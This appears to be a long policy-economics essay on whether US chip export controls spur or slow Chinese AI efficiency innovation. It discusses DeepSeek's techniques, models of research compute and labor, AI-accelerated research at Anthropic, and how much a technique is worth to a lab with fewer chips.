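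Scarcity also gave DeepSeek a reason to try a technique aimed more directly at its hardware's slow links. It designed a number format based on logarithms to compress data before sending it. The format was more accurate than ordinary 8-bit formats at the same size, but DeepSeek dropped it because converting the numbers on that hardware could add 50 to 100 percent to communication time.

### Multi-head latent attention

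Multi-head latent attention (MLA) reduces the memory a model needs to serve users. When a language model writes an answer, it looks back at all the earlier tokens. For each one, it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. The model uses the key to determine how relevant the token is, and the value holds the information the token contributes. These keys and values make up the KV cache, which grows with the length of the conversation. The chip has to read the cache to generate each new token, so memory often limits speed more than arithmetic does.

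A standard model has many attention heads, each of which captures different relationships between tokens, and it stores separate keys and values for each head. MLA compresses the keys and values of all heads into one short list of numbers and stores only that list. The model learns during training how to compress them with little loss of useful information. V3 needs about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B and 328 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, that is about 7 gigabytes for V3, 52 for Llama and 33 for Qwen.

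DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA), which shrinks the cache of keys and values, with its V2 model in May 2024. The United States didn't restrict exports of high-bandwidth memory to China until that December, so the memory rule can't have caused DeepSeek to develop MLA. American companies with plenty of chips also wanted a smaller cache. In 2019, Google's Noam Shazeer published a simpler method, multi-query attention, in which all the attention heads share one set of keys and values. Grouped-query attention, a compromise between this and the standard design, followed in 2023, and Meta used it in Llama.

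DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng gave a different account of MLA's origin in his July 2024 interview, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* published in translation. He said a young researcher had reviewed how attention mechanisms had developed and wanted to design an alternative. DeepSeek then formed a team, which spent months getting it to work. Liang didn't present MLA as a response to the controls, but he did say that DeepSeek studied new model structures to get stronger models from limited resources, so the shortage of chips may have helped the idea win support.

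### Sparse attention and 4-bit weights in V4

DeepSeek's V4 models, which it described in 2026, can process up to a million tokens at once. In an ordinary model, the computation for attention grows with the square of the text's length, because the model compares each token with every earlier one. V4 avoids most of these comparisons by alternating two kinds of attention layer.

The first kind uses compressed sparse attention. It combines the stored entries for every four tokens into one, with overlap between neighboring groups, so a million tokens leave about 250,000 entries. A small component called the indexer then scores each entry's relevance to the current token:

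I(t, s) = Σₕ w(t, h) × ReLU(q(t, h) · K(s))

Here q(t, h) represents the kind of entry relevant to token t, according to the indexer's head h, and K(s) is a short description of entry s. Their product is large when the two match. ReLU sets negative products to zero, and the weight w(t, h) determines how much each head counts. The larger model, V4-Pro, keeps only the 1,024 highest-scoring entries. It also uses the most recent 128 tokens uncompressed, because nearby words usually matter most.

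The second kind of layer compresses every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries, only about 7,800 for a million tokens. These layers keep a rough view of the whole text, while the sparse layers pick out details.

With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27 percent as many operations per token as DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, and 10 percent as much memory for the cache, even though it has more active parameters. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10 percent of the operations and 7 percent of the memory. The savings are largest for very long texts, and these figures are a poor guide to the savings on short questions.

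DeepSeek also stores the weights of V4's experts as 4-bit numbers, which take half the memory of 8-bit ones. To limit the damage from rounding, it trained the model with the rounding in place. The calculations still run in 8 bits, according to Glenn K. Lockwood's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. On existing chips, combining 4-bit weights with 8-bit data is no faster at peak than using 8 bits for both, so the gain for now is mostly in memory. DeepSeek thinks future hardware could make the combination a third more efficient.

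Saving memory has become more useful to Chinese labs since the December 2024 limits on high-bandwidth memory, so the timing fits the scarcity argument better here than it does for MLA. But long texts take a lot of memory at every lab. American companies also sell models that read whole code repositories or work through long tasks, and every token in the cache takes up memory that could serve another customer.

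V4's attention also runs on powerful chips. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) runs V4-Flash on two Nvidia B200s, which are much more powerful than the H100, to test its own attention method against DeepSeek's sparse attention. Much of V4 builds on earlier work from elsewhere. Its attention layers use Shazeer's multi-query design, and *DeepSeek-V4* credits OpenAI with a method for preventing extreme values in training.

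The V3 communication work remains the best case for invention caused by chip controls. The controls may have changed how hard and how soon DeepSeek worked on 8-bit training, MLA and sparse attention, but other labs had reasons to pursue the same savings. The Internet Governance Project makes a broader claim based on DeepSeek-OCR, a system that stores text as compressed images. The system recovers 97 percent of the text correctly at tenfold compression and about 60 percent at twentyfold. The group presents this as a product of scarcity, but any company that pays for compute has a reason to want cheaper document processing.

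It is also hard to know what American labs would have done under the same limits. They publish much less about their methods than DeepSeek does, so the techniques outsiders can see are disproportionately Chinese. Brookings wrote that Chinese engineers were innovating in ways that their American counterparts were not, but an outsider could not have checked that.

### Why DeepSeek and not every Chinese lab

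Scarcity alone does not seem to be enough to produce techniques like DeepSeek's, since most Chinese labs have not done so. In the July 2024 interview, Liang's interviewer said that most Chinese companies simply copied the design of Meta's Llama models. Liang blamed chip bans rather than money for his company's difficulties. But he estimated that, nearly two years into the controls, China's best labs still needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model structure and training methods, and another factor of two to how well labs used their data.

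Liang described obstacles to innovation that have little to do with chips. He thought Chinese companies lacked confidence and knew too little about how to organize talented people for research. He also said that more investment does not necessarily produce more innovation, and that Chinese firms had become used to making money from other people's inventions.

DeepSeek was also unusually well supplied for a Chinese startup. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had 10,000 A100s, a number the interviewer said no other Chinese company outside the technology giants could match. The analyst Dylan Patel guessed that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. Liang said that any employee with an idea could use the training cluster without approval. The Chinese startup best known for inventing efficiency techniques thus had many chips and few restrictions on experimenting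 with them, which is evidence against the view that scarcity was the main cause.

A plausible reply is that DeepSeek still had far fewer chips than OpenAI or Google, and that invention requires enough compute to try out ideas but too little to ignore efficiency. If so, moderate controls encourage invention, while much stricter ones might stop it. The controls that produced the H800 were moderate in this sense, because they left Chinese labs with a good chip that had one important weakness.

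DeepSeek's chip supply has since changed but remains mixed. According to leaked minutes of a 2026 investor meeting, reported in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Huawei had allocated the company 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips. Liang reportedly said that bigger competitors needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He also reportedly said that DeepSeek bought from Huawei mainly to support a domestic industry, and was cautiously optimistic about training on its hardware. If DeepSeek does so, it will have to invent methods for an inferior substitute, much as the British mills did. But if Liang's explanation is right, its motive will be partly national policy and only partly a lack of other chips.

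### Who gains from published techniques

American labs can also use the techniques that Chinese labs publish. DeepSeek has released its main models openly since R1, along with detailed reports. After it described V2, the former OpenAI employee Andrew Carr applied the training setup to his own models, according to ChinaTalk. The code DeepSeek released for overlapping communication and calculation in V4 is written for Nvidia's chips. Its engineers also recommend improvements to chip designers. Zhao and colleagues asked for hardware that handles separate scaling factors for small groups of numbers, and praised Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American labs can buy freely, for supporting this.

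If a Chinese lab publishes a technique that everyone can use equally well, the ratio of effective compute between the two countries does not change. Suppose American labs have six times as much compute and the technique has a compute-equivalent gain of 3. Both sides' effective compute triples, so the American advantage is still sixfold, though American labs gain six times as much effective compute as Chinese labs in absolute terms. If the Chinese lab keeps the technique secret, the American advantage falls to twofold until American labs find or obtain it.

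Chinese inventiveness weakens the controls less than the number of inventions suggests, because labs with unrestricted chips can also use most of DeepSeek's techniques. The exceptions are techniques that suit only restricted hardware, which help Chinese labs and are of little use to anyone else. DeepSeek-V3's avoidance of tensor parallelism is partly of this kind.

Publishing methods may also make stolen ones less valuable. A Chinese startup that can read DeepSeek's reports has less need to break into an American lab for a similar method. But this applies only to methods that Chinese labs have already found, and Liang's fourfold estimate implied that in 2024 they had not yet found many others.

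Liang gave several reasons for publishing. He thought secrecy protects a company only temporarily and that its lasting advantage is a team that keeps learning. He also thought publishing attracts researchers, who like to see others build on their work. In his view there are no real secrets in technology, but copying takes time and money. A competitor that reads a paper still has to make the technique work in its own system.

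The Chinese government has made secrecy easier. Its Regulations on Trade Secret Protection, which took effect in 2026, are the first Chinese rules to protect data and algorithms as trade secrets, according to OODA Loop's *China Adds Data and AI to Trade Secret Rules to Block Leaks*. Companies must take measures such as limiting access to files by rank, hiding sensitive details and tracking what users do. The rules also set strict security requirements for remote work and for projects with foreign companies. Beijing wants to prevent technology leaks as its rivalry with the United States intensifies.

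The trade secret rules still let a company publish a technique it decides isn't worth keeping secret, and DeepSeek described V4's architecture in detail the same year. The leaked minutes suggest that Liang still expects future AI systems to be open. But the rules give other labs a stronger legal basis for secrecy, and commercial pressure could also make them more secretive as their models become more profitable.

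If Chinese labs publish less, American labs will probably lose access to training methods first. A lab that releases a model's weights has to reveal most of the model's architecture so that others can run it, so a design such as V4's sparse attention would be hard to hide. The lab can still withhold how it scheduled the training run, which experiments failed and how it prepared the data. Those details would also help a rival most in training its next model.

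Secrecy would have drawbacks for Chinese labs too. They learn from one another's reports, and outside researchers sometimes improve the methods they publish. One group, for example, found that DualPipe didn't need its second direction. A lab that keeps a method secret has to find such improvements with its own staff and chips.

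## The case that fewer chips also mean fewer new techniques

Labs need chips to test new efficiency techniques, so some supporters of chip controls conclude that a country with fewer chips will discover fewer techniques. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on AI competition between the United States and China, states this view most clearly. It describes algorithmic improvements as "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". More chips let a lab run more experiments, which lead to more techniques, and each technique makes all the lab's chips more productive. In the formula for effective compute, E = A × C, chip controls would then lower C directly and also slow the growth of A.

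Anthropic accepts that Chinese labs are innovating but thinks their innovations have not made up for the missing chips. It cites complaints about scarce compute from executives at leading Chinese labs, but these could just as well be about compute for training or serving models as about compute for research.

Anthropic has a commercial interest here too, because tighter chip controls would weaken its Chinese competitors. But outsiders can roughly check its claim about experiments by looking at how much compute earlier techniques took.

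Amodei made a related argument in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that labs constantly find large and small ideas that make models more efficient (quoted in Willison 2025). He rejected the claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions, and said that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions (extracts in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls*). PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that he thought reasoning models had reached a "crossover point" at which several companies could temporarily build good ones. He expected this to end soon, as everyone used more compute on them. Nearly two years later, Chinese labs still release reasoning models that trail the frontier by months rather than years, so any such change has been slower than he suggested.

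### Why finding techniques takes chips

Suppose a lab has 100 ideas for improving its next model. It tests each idea in a run a thousandth the size of the final training run, retests the ten best at a hundredth of the size, and tries the winner at a tenth. Each round uses about a tenth of the final run's compute, so the whole search uses about 30 percent. With a sixth as much research compute, a lab could run 50 of the small tests and none of the larger ones, or it could run the full search and take six times as long.

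Labs need the larger rounds because small tests can mislead. Whitfill and Wu (2025) point out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that an algorithm that works well for a model the size of GPT-2 might work badly for one the size of GPT-4. Small tests can also miss techniques whose benefits depend on scale. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, such techniques may account for much of the measured progress in efficiency. DeepSeek, for example, tested 8-bit training on a model about a third the size of V3.

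Other techniques take little computation to test but many chips. A new way to schedule data transfers between chips gives the same mathematical result as the old way, so engineers don't have to train a whole model to check it. But they need a large cluster for a short time to see whether it is faster.

### How much compute past techniques took

The best evidence against Anthropic's view is Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). Barnett listed 36 techniques used in pretraining, the main phase of training, for Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3, including those inherited from earlier versions of the models. Where the paper that introduced a technique gave enough detail, he calculated the total operations in all its experiments and the combined speed of the chips its researchers used.

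Many of the techniques took very little computing power to develop, and nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations. Google researchers developed the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, on a single machine with eight chips that together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate attention, took hardware equal to about two and a half H100s. ZeRO, which helps labs train large models across many chips, took a negligible number of operations but needed hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

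Barnett then asked how many of the techniques researchers could have developed under a strict limit on computing. About half would still have been possible if no project could have used more operations than OpenAI needed to train GPT-2 in 2019. A limit of eight H100s per project gives about the same result. He concluded that chip controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because their existing hardware is probably sufficient. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks the benefits of slower AI progress would probably outweigh the drawbacks, so he would have preferred a different finding.

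New techniques are taking more compute, however. Among techniques that took more than negligible operations, the number of operations rose about 2.5-fold a year (95 percent interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware used rose about 2.1-fold a year. Computing power per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more on experiments. If these trends continue, the median technique in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks compute limits at that level might slow progress.

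Even those amounts are small for a large Chinese company. At full speed, 1,000 H100s perform 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, though in practice this might take a month. Huawei's campus at Horinger, with its estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, could run about 80 such projects at once. So chip controls put few individual techniques beyond the reach of China's best-equipped companies.

But chip controls limit the total number of chips, while Barnett's hypothetical caps limit the size of each project. A lab with fewer chips can run fewer projects at the same time. Barnett's catalog shows that Chinese labs could develop most techniques of this kind, but not how quickly they would find them.

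Barnett's analysis also leaves out much of the compute that research uses. He counted only the experiments in the published papers, and he notes that failed attempts may have used a lot more. He did not count later work that confirmed a technique on larger models, which often takes much more compute than the original experiments. The analysis also excludes unpublished techniques from closed labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which often work at the largest scales. It excludes all techniques for later stages of training, including the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. Barnett also did not measure how much each technique is worth, so the half that researchers could have developed under the caps may account for more or less than half of the gains.

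Some of the omissions may make the catalog overstate how much compute it takes to develop new techniques. The researchers in the catalog had no strict limit on compute and may have used more than they needed. With fewer chips, they would probably have run smaller experiments and stopped unpromising ones sooner. Barnett also thinks they would have turned to techniques that take less compute to develop, a form of induced innovation.

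The catalog also shows how much labs borrow from one another. DeepSeek developed only 5 of the 17 techniques Barnett listed for V3, and even that is probably an overestimate, because developers tend to cite their own work. A lab with little research compute can still build an efficient model as long as others publish their findings.

### How much slower a lab with fewer chips would be

Economists and AI forecasters describe research as the product of labor and research compute. One such model comes from Ryan Greenblatt, who discusses how much AI speeds up researchers in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. In this model,

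speed of progress ∝ L^0.55 × R^0.45

L is research labor and R is research compute. Suppose a Chinese lab and an American lab have equally good methods and the same number of researchers, but the Chinese lab has a sixth of the research compute. Its speed is then (1/6)^0.45, or about 45 percent of the American lab's. To keep up, it would need 4.3 times as many researchers of the same quality.

If the American lab's efficiency grows sixfold a year, the central estimate from Ho and colleagues, the Chinese lab's would grow about 2.2-fold. After a year, the American lab's methods would be 2.7 times as efficient as the Chinese lab's if the Chinese lab learned nothing from anyone else. A stolen or published technique would then be worth a lot to the Chinese lab.

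The exponents are rough guesses, and the sixfold ratio is for whole countries. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates the national gap at nine to one, but a leading American lab's advantage over a Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to one. With the 3.5 to one ratio, the formula puts the Chinese lab's speed at 57 percent of the American lab's.

The result depends even more on σ, the elasticity of substitution, here between labor and research compute. Researchers can make up for some missing compute by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. Greenblatt's formula assumes that σ is 1. The general version is

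speed ∝ (0.45 × R^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.55 × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here R and L are the Chinese lab's research compute and labor as fractions of the American lab's. With R at one sixth, the Chinese lab would have these speeds relative to the American lab:

| σ | Equally many researchers | Twice as many researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (good substitutes) | 56% | 99% |
| 1 (Greenblatt's formula) | 45% | 65% |
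| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 31% | 34% |
| close to 0 (no substitution) | 17% | 17% |

If labor and compute are good substitutes, China could nearly make up for a sixfold shortage of research compute with twice as many researchers. If they are very poor substitutes, extra researchers hardly help, and Anthropic's argument is strongest.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. Labs responded by using far more compute for each employee, which gave an estimate of 2.58.

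They then tried a second version, in which research depends on how many experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest model. The largest models grew so fast that these experiments became more expensive even as each operation became cheaper. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on them, which suggests that staff could not replace the experiments. The estimate of σ in this version was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

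The data can't show which version is right, because they consist of 27 yearly observations from four companies, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess many of the numbers. They assumed that every lab's research compute was always a third of its training compute, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. That made the number of large experiments a lab could run constant, which they admit could make the second estimate badly wrong.

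The second version also supports Anthropic's view less than it seems to, because it counts experiments relative to the size of a lab's own final training run. If a Chinese lab has a sixth of its American rival's research compute and also trains its models with a sixth of the compute, it can run as many of these experiments as the rival and would improve its methods just as fast. It falls behind only if it wants to train models as large as the American ones, or if the best techniques are useful only at sizes it doesn't have the compute to test.

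Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go further and assume that research compute is the only input that limits algorithmic progress. In their model,

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × R^λ

The left side is the rate at which algorithmic efficiency A improves, and λ measures how much additional research compute helps. If β is above zero, each percentage gain in efficiency is harder to achieve than the last. Eventually, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research compute, so halving the growth rate of research compute also halves the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency.

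Whitfill and colleagues used this to forecast models' time horizons. The evaluation organization METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The researchers projected from OpenAI's spending plans that compute growth would slow from about 2028, which would delay the first model with a one-month time horizon from 2029 to 2033.

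Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model against two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in size. Time horizons rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families. This supports the link between training compute and capability, but it doesn't test whether research compute drives the discovery of techniques. In an appendix, they add human labor to the model, and a slowdown in compute then hinders progress less if labs keep hiring at the old rate.

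In the model, a Chinese lab that always has a sixth of an American lab's compute eventually improves its methods at the same rate as the American lab, because the ideas it has yet to find are easier than those the American lab is working on. Its lag then stays at the time it takes compute to grow sixfold. OpenAI's compute grew roughly 3.3-fold a year between 2018 and 2025, so the lag would be about a year and a half. Chip controls would make the lag grow only if they slowed the growth of Chinese compute relative to American compute.

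A lag of a year and a half is longer than most estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models. This may be partly because research compute matters less than Whitfill and colleagues assume. They also leave out what a lab learns from its rivals, and Chinese labs learn a lot from papers, products and distillation.

### When AI does part of the research

Anthropic expects new techniques to depend more on chips as AI models do more of the research. These models run on chips, so a lab short of chips would also be short of research labor. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of AI researchers a lab can run is proportional to the compute it has for running them divided by the compute each one needs. If AI did all the research, a lab with a sixth of the chips and equally good models would have a sixth of the labor as well as a sixth of the research compute. Its research speed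 would fall from 45 percent of the American lab's to 17 percent.

That calculation assumes that twice as many AI researchers with twice as many chips make progress twice as fast. In practice they would duplicate some work and wait for one another's results. Parrack allows for this and estimates that a 3.5-fold advantage in compute might make research about 1.9 times as fast. If returns diminish at the same rate, a sixfold advantage would make it about 2.5 times as fast, so the Chinese lab would still reach about 40 percent of the American lab's speed.

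AI already seems to be speeding up research at Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. Their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Other ways of analyzing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

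METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't check how METR reached the 80 percent figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

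Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why AI must speed up researchers much more than twofold to double the speed of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Capability depends on both training compute and techniques. If each had contributed half of past progress, and training compute kept growing at its old rate, techniques would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding techniques takes both labor and research compute, and if the two matter equally, labor must increase by the square of the speedup in techniques, or four to nine times. Because ideas also get harder to find, she thinks the current figure may be about ten. Anthropic employees informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

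Cotra's calculation assumes that research compute did not grow faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks it probably did grow faster. If AI lets researchers produce and code many more ideas, a lab has a strong reason to buy or reassign chips to test them. One employee told METR that researchers were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration but, as Tadepalli points out, not research compute.

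Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula to divide the acceleration between AI and research compute. If AI makes researchers ten times as productive and the lab also increases research compute tenfold, research speeds up by a factor of 10^0.55 × 10^0.45 = 10. On a logarithmic scale, labor contributes 55 percent of that speedup and compute 45 percent. Dividing METR's 80 percent in the same proportions attributes about 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and about 36 percent to research compute. The remaining 20 percent has other causes.

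The weak point is the assumption that Anthropic can add research compute without its cost rising. Anthropic must buy extra chips or divert them from training and serving customers, and it gives up more as it takes more. If it added less compute, AI deserves more of the credit. By Tadepalli's calculation, AI's share reaches 80 percent only if the cost of additional compute rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly reporting how the company divides its compute, which would help settle the matter.

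If Tadepalli is right, Chinese labs will benefit less from AI researchers than American labs will, even if the Chinese models are just as good. A lab that makes its researchers ten times as productive but can't get more chips speeds up by a factor of only 10^0.55, or about 3.5. METR foresaw no serious shortage of compute for experiments at Anthropic over the next year, but Anthropic can buy chips freely. If METR's higher figure for AI's share is right, and the reason is that labor matters more than Greenblatt's formula assumes, then a shortage of chips for experiments is less of a handicap. A Chinese lab would still need good models and enough chips to run them.

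Compute could also limit how far this acceleration goes in any country. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI progress would keep accelerating without more human researchers or chips only if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual effect since coding agents arrived is 9 percent, though it has been increasing. They warn that a shortage of compute for experiments could weaken the effect, and note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute.

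AI systems that do research could also reduce the need for experiments by predicting more accurately which ideas will work at full scale. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, if a lab could learn as much from a run a thousandth the size of its final one as from a full-size run, it could do a thousand times as many useful experiments with the same chips. A Chinese lab short of research compute would gain a lot from AI that was good at these predictions, and so would an American lab that wanted to use its larger supply of chips to test more ideas.

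## What an efficiency technique is worth to a lab with fewer chips

All three arguments depend on how much an efficiency technique is worth to a lab with few chips. The answer can depend on whether the lab measures that worth in better models, time saved or money.

### Better models

Suppose a lab's capability is F(x), where x = A × C is its effective compute. A technique with a compute-equivalent gain of g raises capability from F(x) to F(gx). If the gain is small, the improvement is proportional to x × F′(x), where F′ is the slope of F. Scarcity makes the technique more valuable if this product rises as x falls, which happens when

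−x F″(x) / F′(x) > 1

F″ is the rate at which the slope changes, so the left side measures how fast the returns to effective compute diminish. Under the logarithmic law that Ho and colleagues assumed, the left side equals 1, so the chip supply makes no difference to the technique's value. Scarcity raises the value only if returns diminish faster than they do under this law.

The table compares an American lab with a Chinese lab that has a sixth as much effective compute. The last column shows the American lab's improvement divided by the Chinese lab's when both adopt the same technique.

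| Capability F(x) | −xF″/F′ | American gain ÷ Chinese gain |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 6 |
| √x | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| log x | 1 | 1 |
| −x^(−0.093) | 1.093 | 0.85 |
| −1/x | 2 | 0.17 |

The exponent in the fourth row comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which measured how fast the prediction errors of small language models fall as compute grows. With that exponent, the Chinese lab gains about 18 percent more than the American one. This law and the logarithmic one are at or close to the boundary, so a sixfold difference in compute changes the value of a technique only slightly.

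A small improvement in a model can be worth a lot or nothing, depending on what the model is used for. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of algorithmic trading, where being slightly better than everyone else brings most of the profit. That favors the lab with the most compute. In handwritten digit recognition, by contrast, programs passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so the leaders had almost nothing left to gain from better methods while everyone else could catch up.

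### Time saved

A lab can also measure a technique's value by the time it saves in reaching a given level of capability. The growth rates here are illustrative. If an American lab's compute grows fourfold a year and its efficiency sixfold, its effective compute grows 24-fold a year. A technique with a threefold gain then saves log 3 / log 24 = 0.35 years, or about 4 months. If a Chinese lab's efficiency also grows sixfold a year but its compute grows only 1.5-fold, its effective compute grows ninefold a year, and the same technique saves it 6 months.

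In this calculation, the time a technique saves depends on how fast a lab's chip supply grows, not on its size. A lab with a sixth of its rival's chips would also save 4 months if its supply grew fourfold a year. Chip controls therefore make a technique save more time only if they slow the growth of Chinese compute, which a one-time cut followed by normal growth wouldn't do.

The difference is larger if having fewer chips also slows a lab's own discoveries. Under Greenblatt's formula, a lab with a sixth of its rival's research compute would improve its methods about 2.2-fold a year instead of sixfold. If its compute grew 1.5-fold a year, an outside technique that tripled efficiency would save it 11 months. In the extreme case, a lab that finds no techniques of its own would save the time it takes to triple its compute, which is about 10 months if compute grows fourfold a year and 2.7 years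 if it grows 1.5-fold.

If fewer chips mean fewer discoveries, Chinese labs have a stronger reason to obtain other people's discoveries. But a technique obtained this way benefits a lab only until the lab would have found it itself.

### Money

A technique that doubles the output of every chip a lab has is worth roughly as much as a second set of chips. Suppose, for illustration, that an American lab has 100,000 chips that cost $30,000 each, while chip controls leave a Chinese lab with 40,000 chips and push the price to $60,000. Doubling output is worth $3 billion to the American lab and $2.4 billion to the Chinese lab. The technique is worth less to the Chinese lab even though each of its chips costs twice as much.

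Scarcity raises the technique's value only if the price rises by a larger factor than the quantity falls. Here the quantity falls by a factor of 2.5, so the price would have to exceed $75,000. This is equivalent to the earlier condition, because a lab that can buy freely adds chips until the last one is worth only what it costs. The price is then proportional to F′(x), the capability that one more chip adds, and price times quantity is proportional to x × F′(x).

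The relevant price is what the lab would pay for one more chip, which can be far above the market price if the lab can't legally buy any. Outsiders can't observe this price, which also depends on how much money the lab has. A startup with a small budget may be unable to pay much for a technique it badly wants, while a state intelligence service that steals for several Chinese companies could count the benefit to all of them.

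### Capability thresholds

The smooth curves above are misleading if what matters is whether a model can do some particular thing, because a technique is then worth most to a lab just below the threshold for doing it. Suppose a model can reliably break into well-defended computer systems only if its developer has at least 100 units of effective compute. A Chinese lab has 40 units and an American lab has 240. A technique that triples effective compute takes the Chinese lab to 120, past the threshold, and adds nothing for the American lab, which was already past it. If the next important capability takes 600 units, the same technique takes the American lab past that threshold, to 720, and leaves the Chinese lab far short at 120.

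Pilz and colleagues call these two cases an access effect, in which better methods let more developers reach a given level, and a performance effect, in which they raise the level that the biggest developers can reach. The biggest developers therefore tend to get each new capability first. A lab with fewer chips is more likely to be just below a capability that its rivals already have. If the American government mainly worries that China will acquire a known dangerous capability, Chinese labs' access to techniques matters more than the logarithmic law suggests, but if it mainly worries about who gets the next one first, keeping techniques exclusive to American labs matters more.

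Most thresholds are gradual, as Pilz and colleagues note. Reinforcement learning provides an example with a measured curve. Khatri and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), studied how a model's reward, its score on the tasks it practices, rises as a lab spends more compute on this stage of training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives their formula, here with slightly different symbols:

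r = r₀ + (r_max − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

The reward follows an S-shaped curve that starts at r₀ and approaches a ceiling, r_max. C_mid is the compute that achieves half the possible gain, and B determines how steep the rise is. A small efficiency gain improves the reward most at C_mid. A lab with less compute therefore benefits more than a lab with more compute when both are above C_mid, but less when both are below it.

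If B = 1 and a technique triples effective compute, a lab at half of C_mid goes from 33 to 60 percent of the possible gain, an improvement of 27 percentage points. A lab with six times as much compute goes from 75 to 90 percent, an improvement of 15 points. But if the smaller lab has only a twentieth of C_mid, it improves by 8 points and the lab with six times as much compute improves by 24. Scarce chips can therefore make the same technique more or less valuable, depending on how far labs have already taken this kind of training.

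### Techniques whose gains depend on scale

All of this assumes that a technique multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every lab. Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption on language models with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. For each design, they measured the compute needed to reach a given loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text.

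They first took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and changed one component at a time. Better placement of normalization, a step that keeps the numbers inside the model in a stable range, improved efficiency by 87 percent. A newer way to represent word order improved it by 44 percent, and a newer activation function by 17 percent. Different schedules for adjusting the learning rate changed efficiency by less than 5 percent. The gains also overlapped, so four updates that together should have made training 3.55 times as efficient as with a 2017-style transformer made it only 1.33 times as efficient. In total, the component changes improved efficiency less than tenfold.

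The transformer replaced the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one word at a time, and its efficiency advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as efficient at reaching a loss of 4.4, which takes much more compute. The gap between the modern transformer and the 2017-style one hardly changed over the same range.

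Dividing compute better between model size and training data also saves more in larger training runs. Kaplan scaling, a rule from 2020, led labs to make large models too big and train them on too little text. The Chinchilla rule corrected this in 2022. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 3.4 for a run of 10²² operations, 7.3 at 10²³ and 17.6 at 10²⁴.

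They estimate that progress between 2012 and 2023 made training 3,360 times as efficient at 2023 levels of compute, and that the transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88 percent of this on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that developers with more compute have gained more from new algorithms. Epoch AI objects that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, so the estimate for frontier models involves "heroically extrapolating" over five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the transformer's and the LSTM's scaling exponents is 25 percent smaller or larger than measured, the total gain could range from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold, even with performance at 10¹⁶ operations held fixed.

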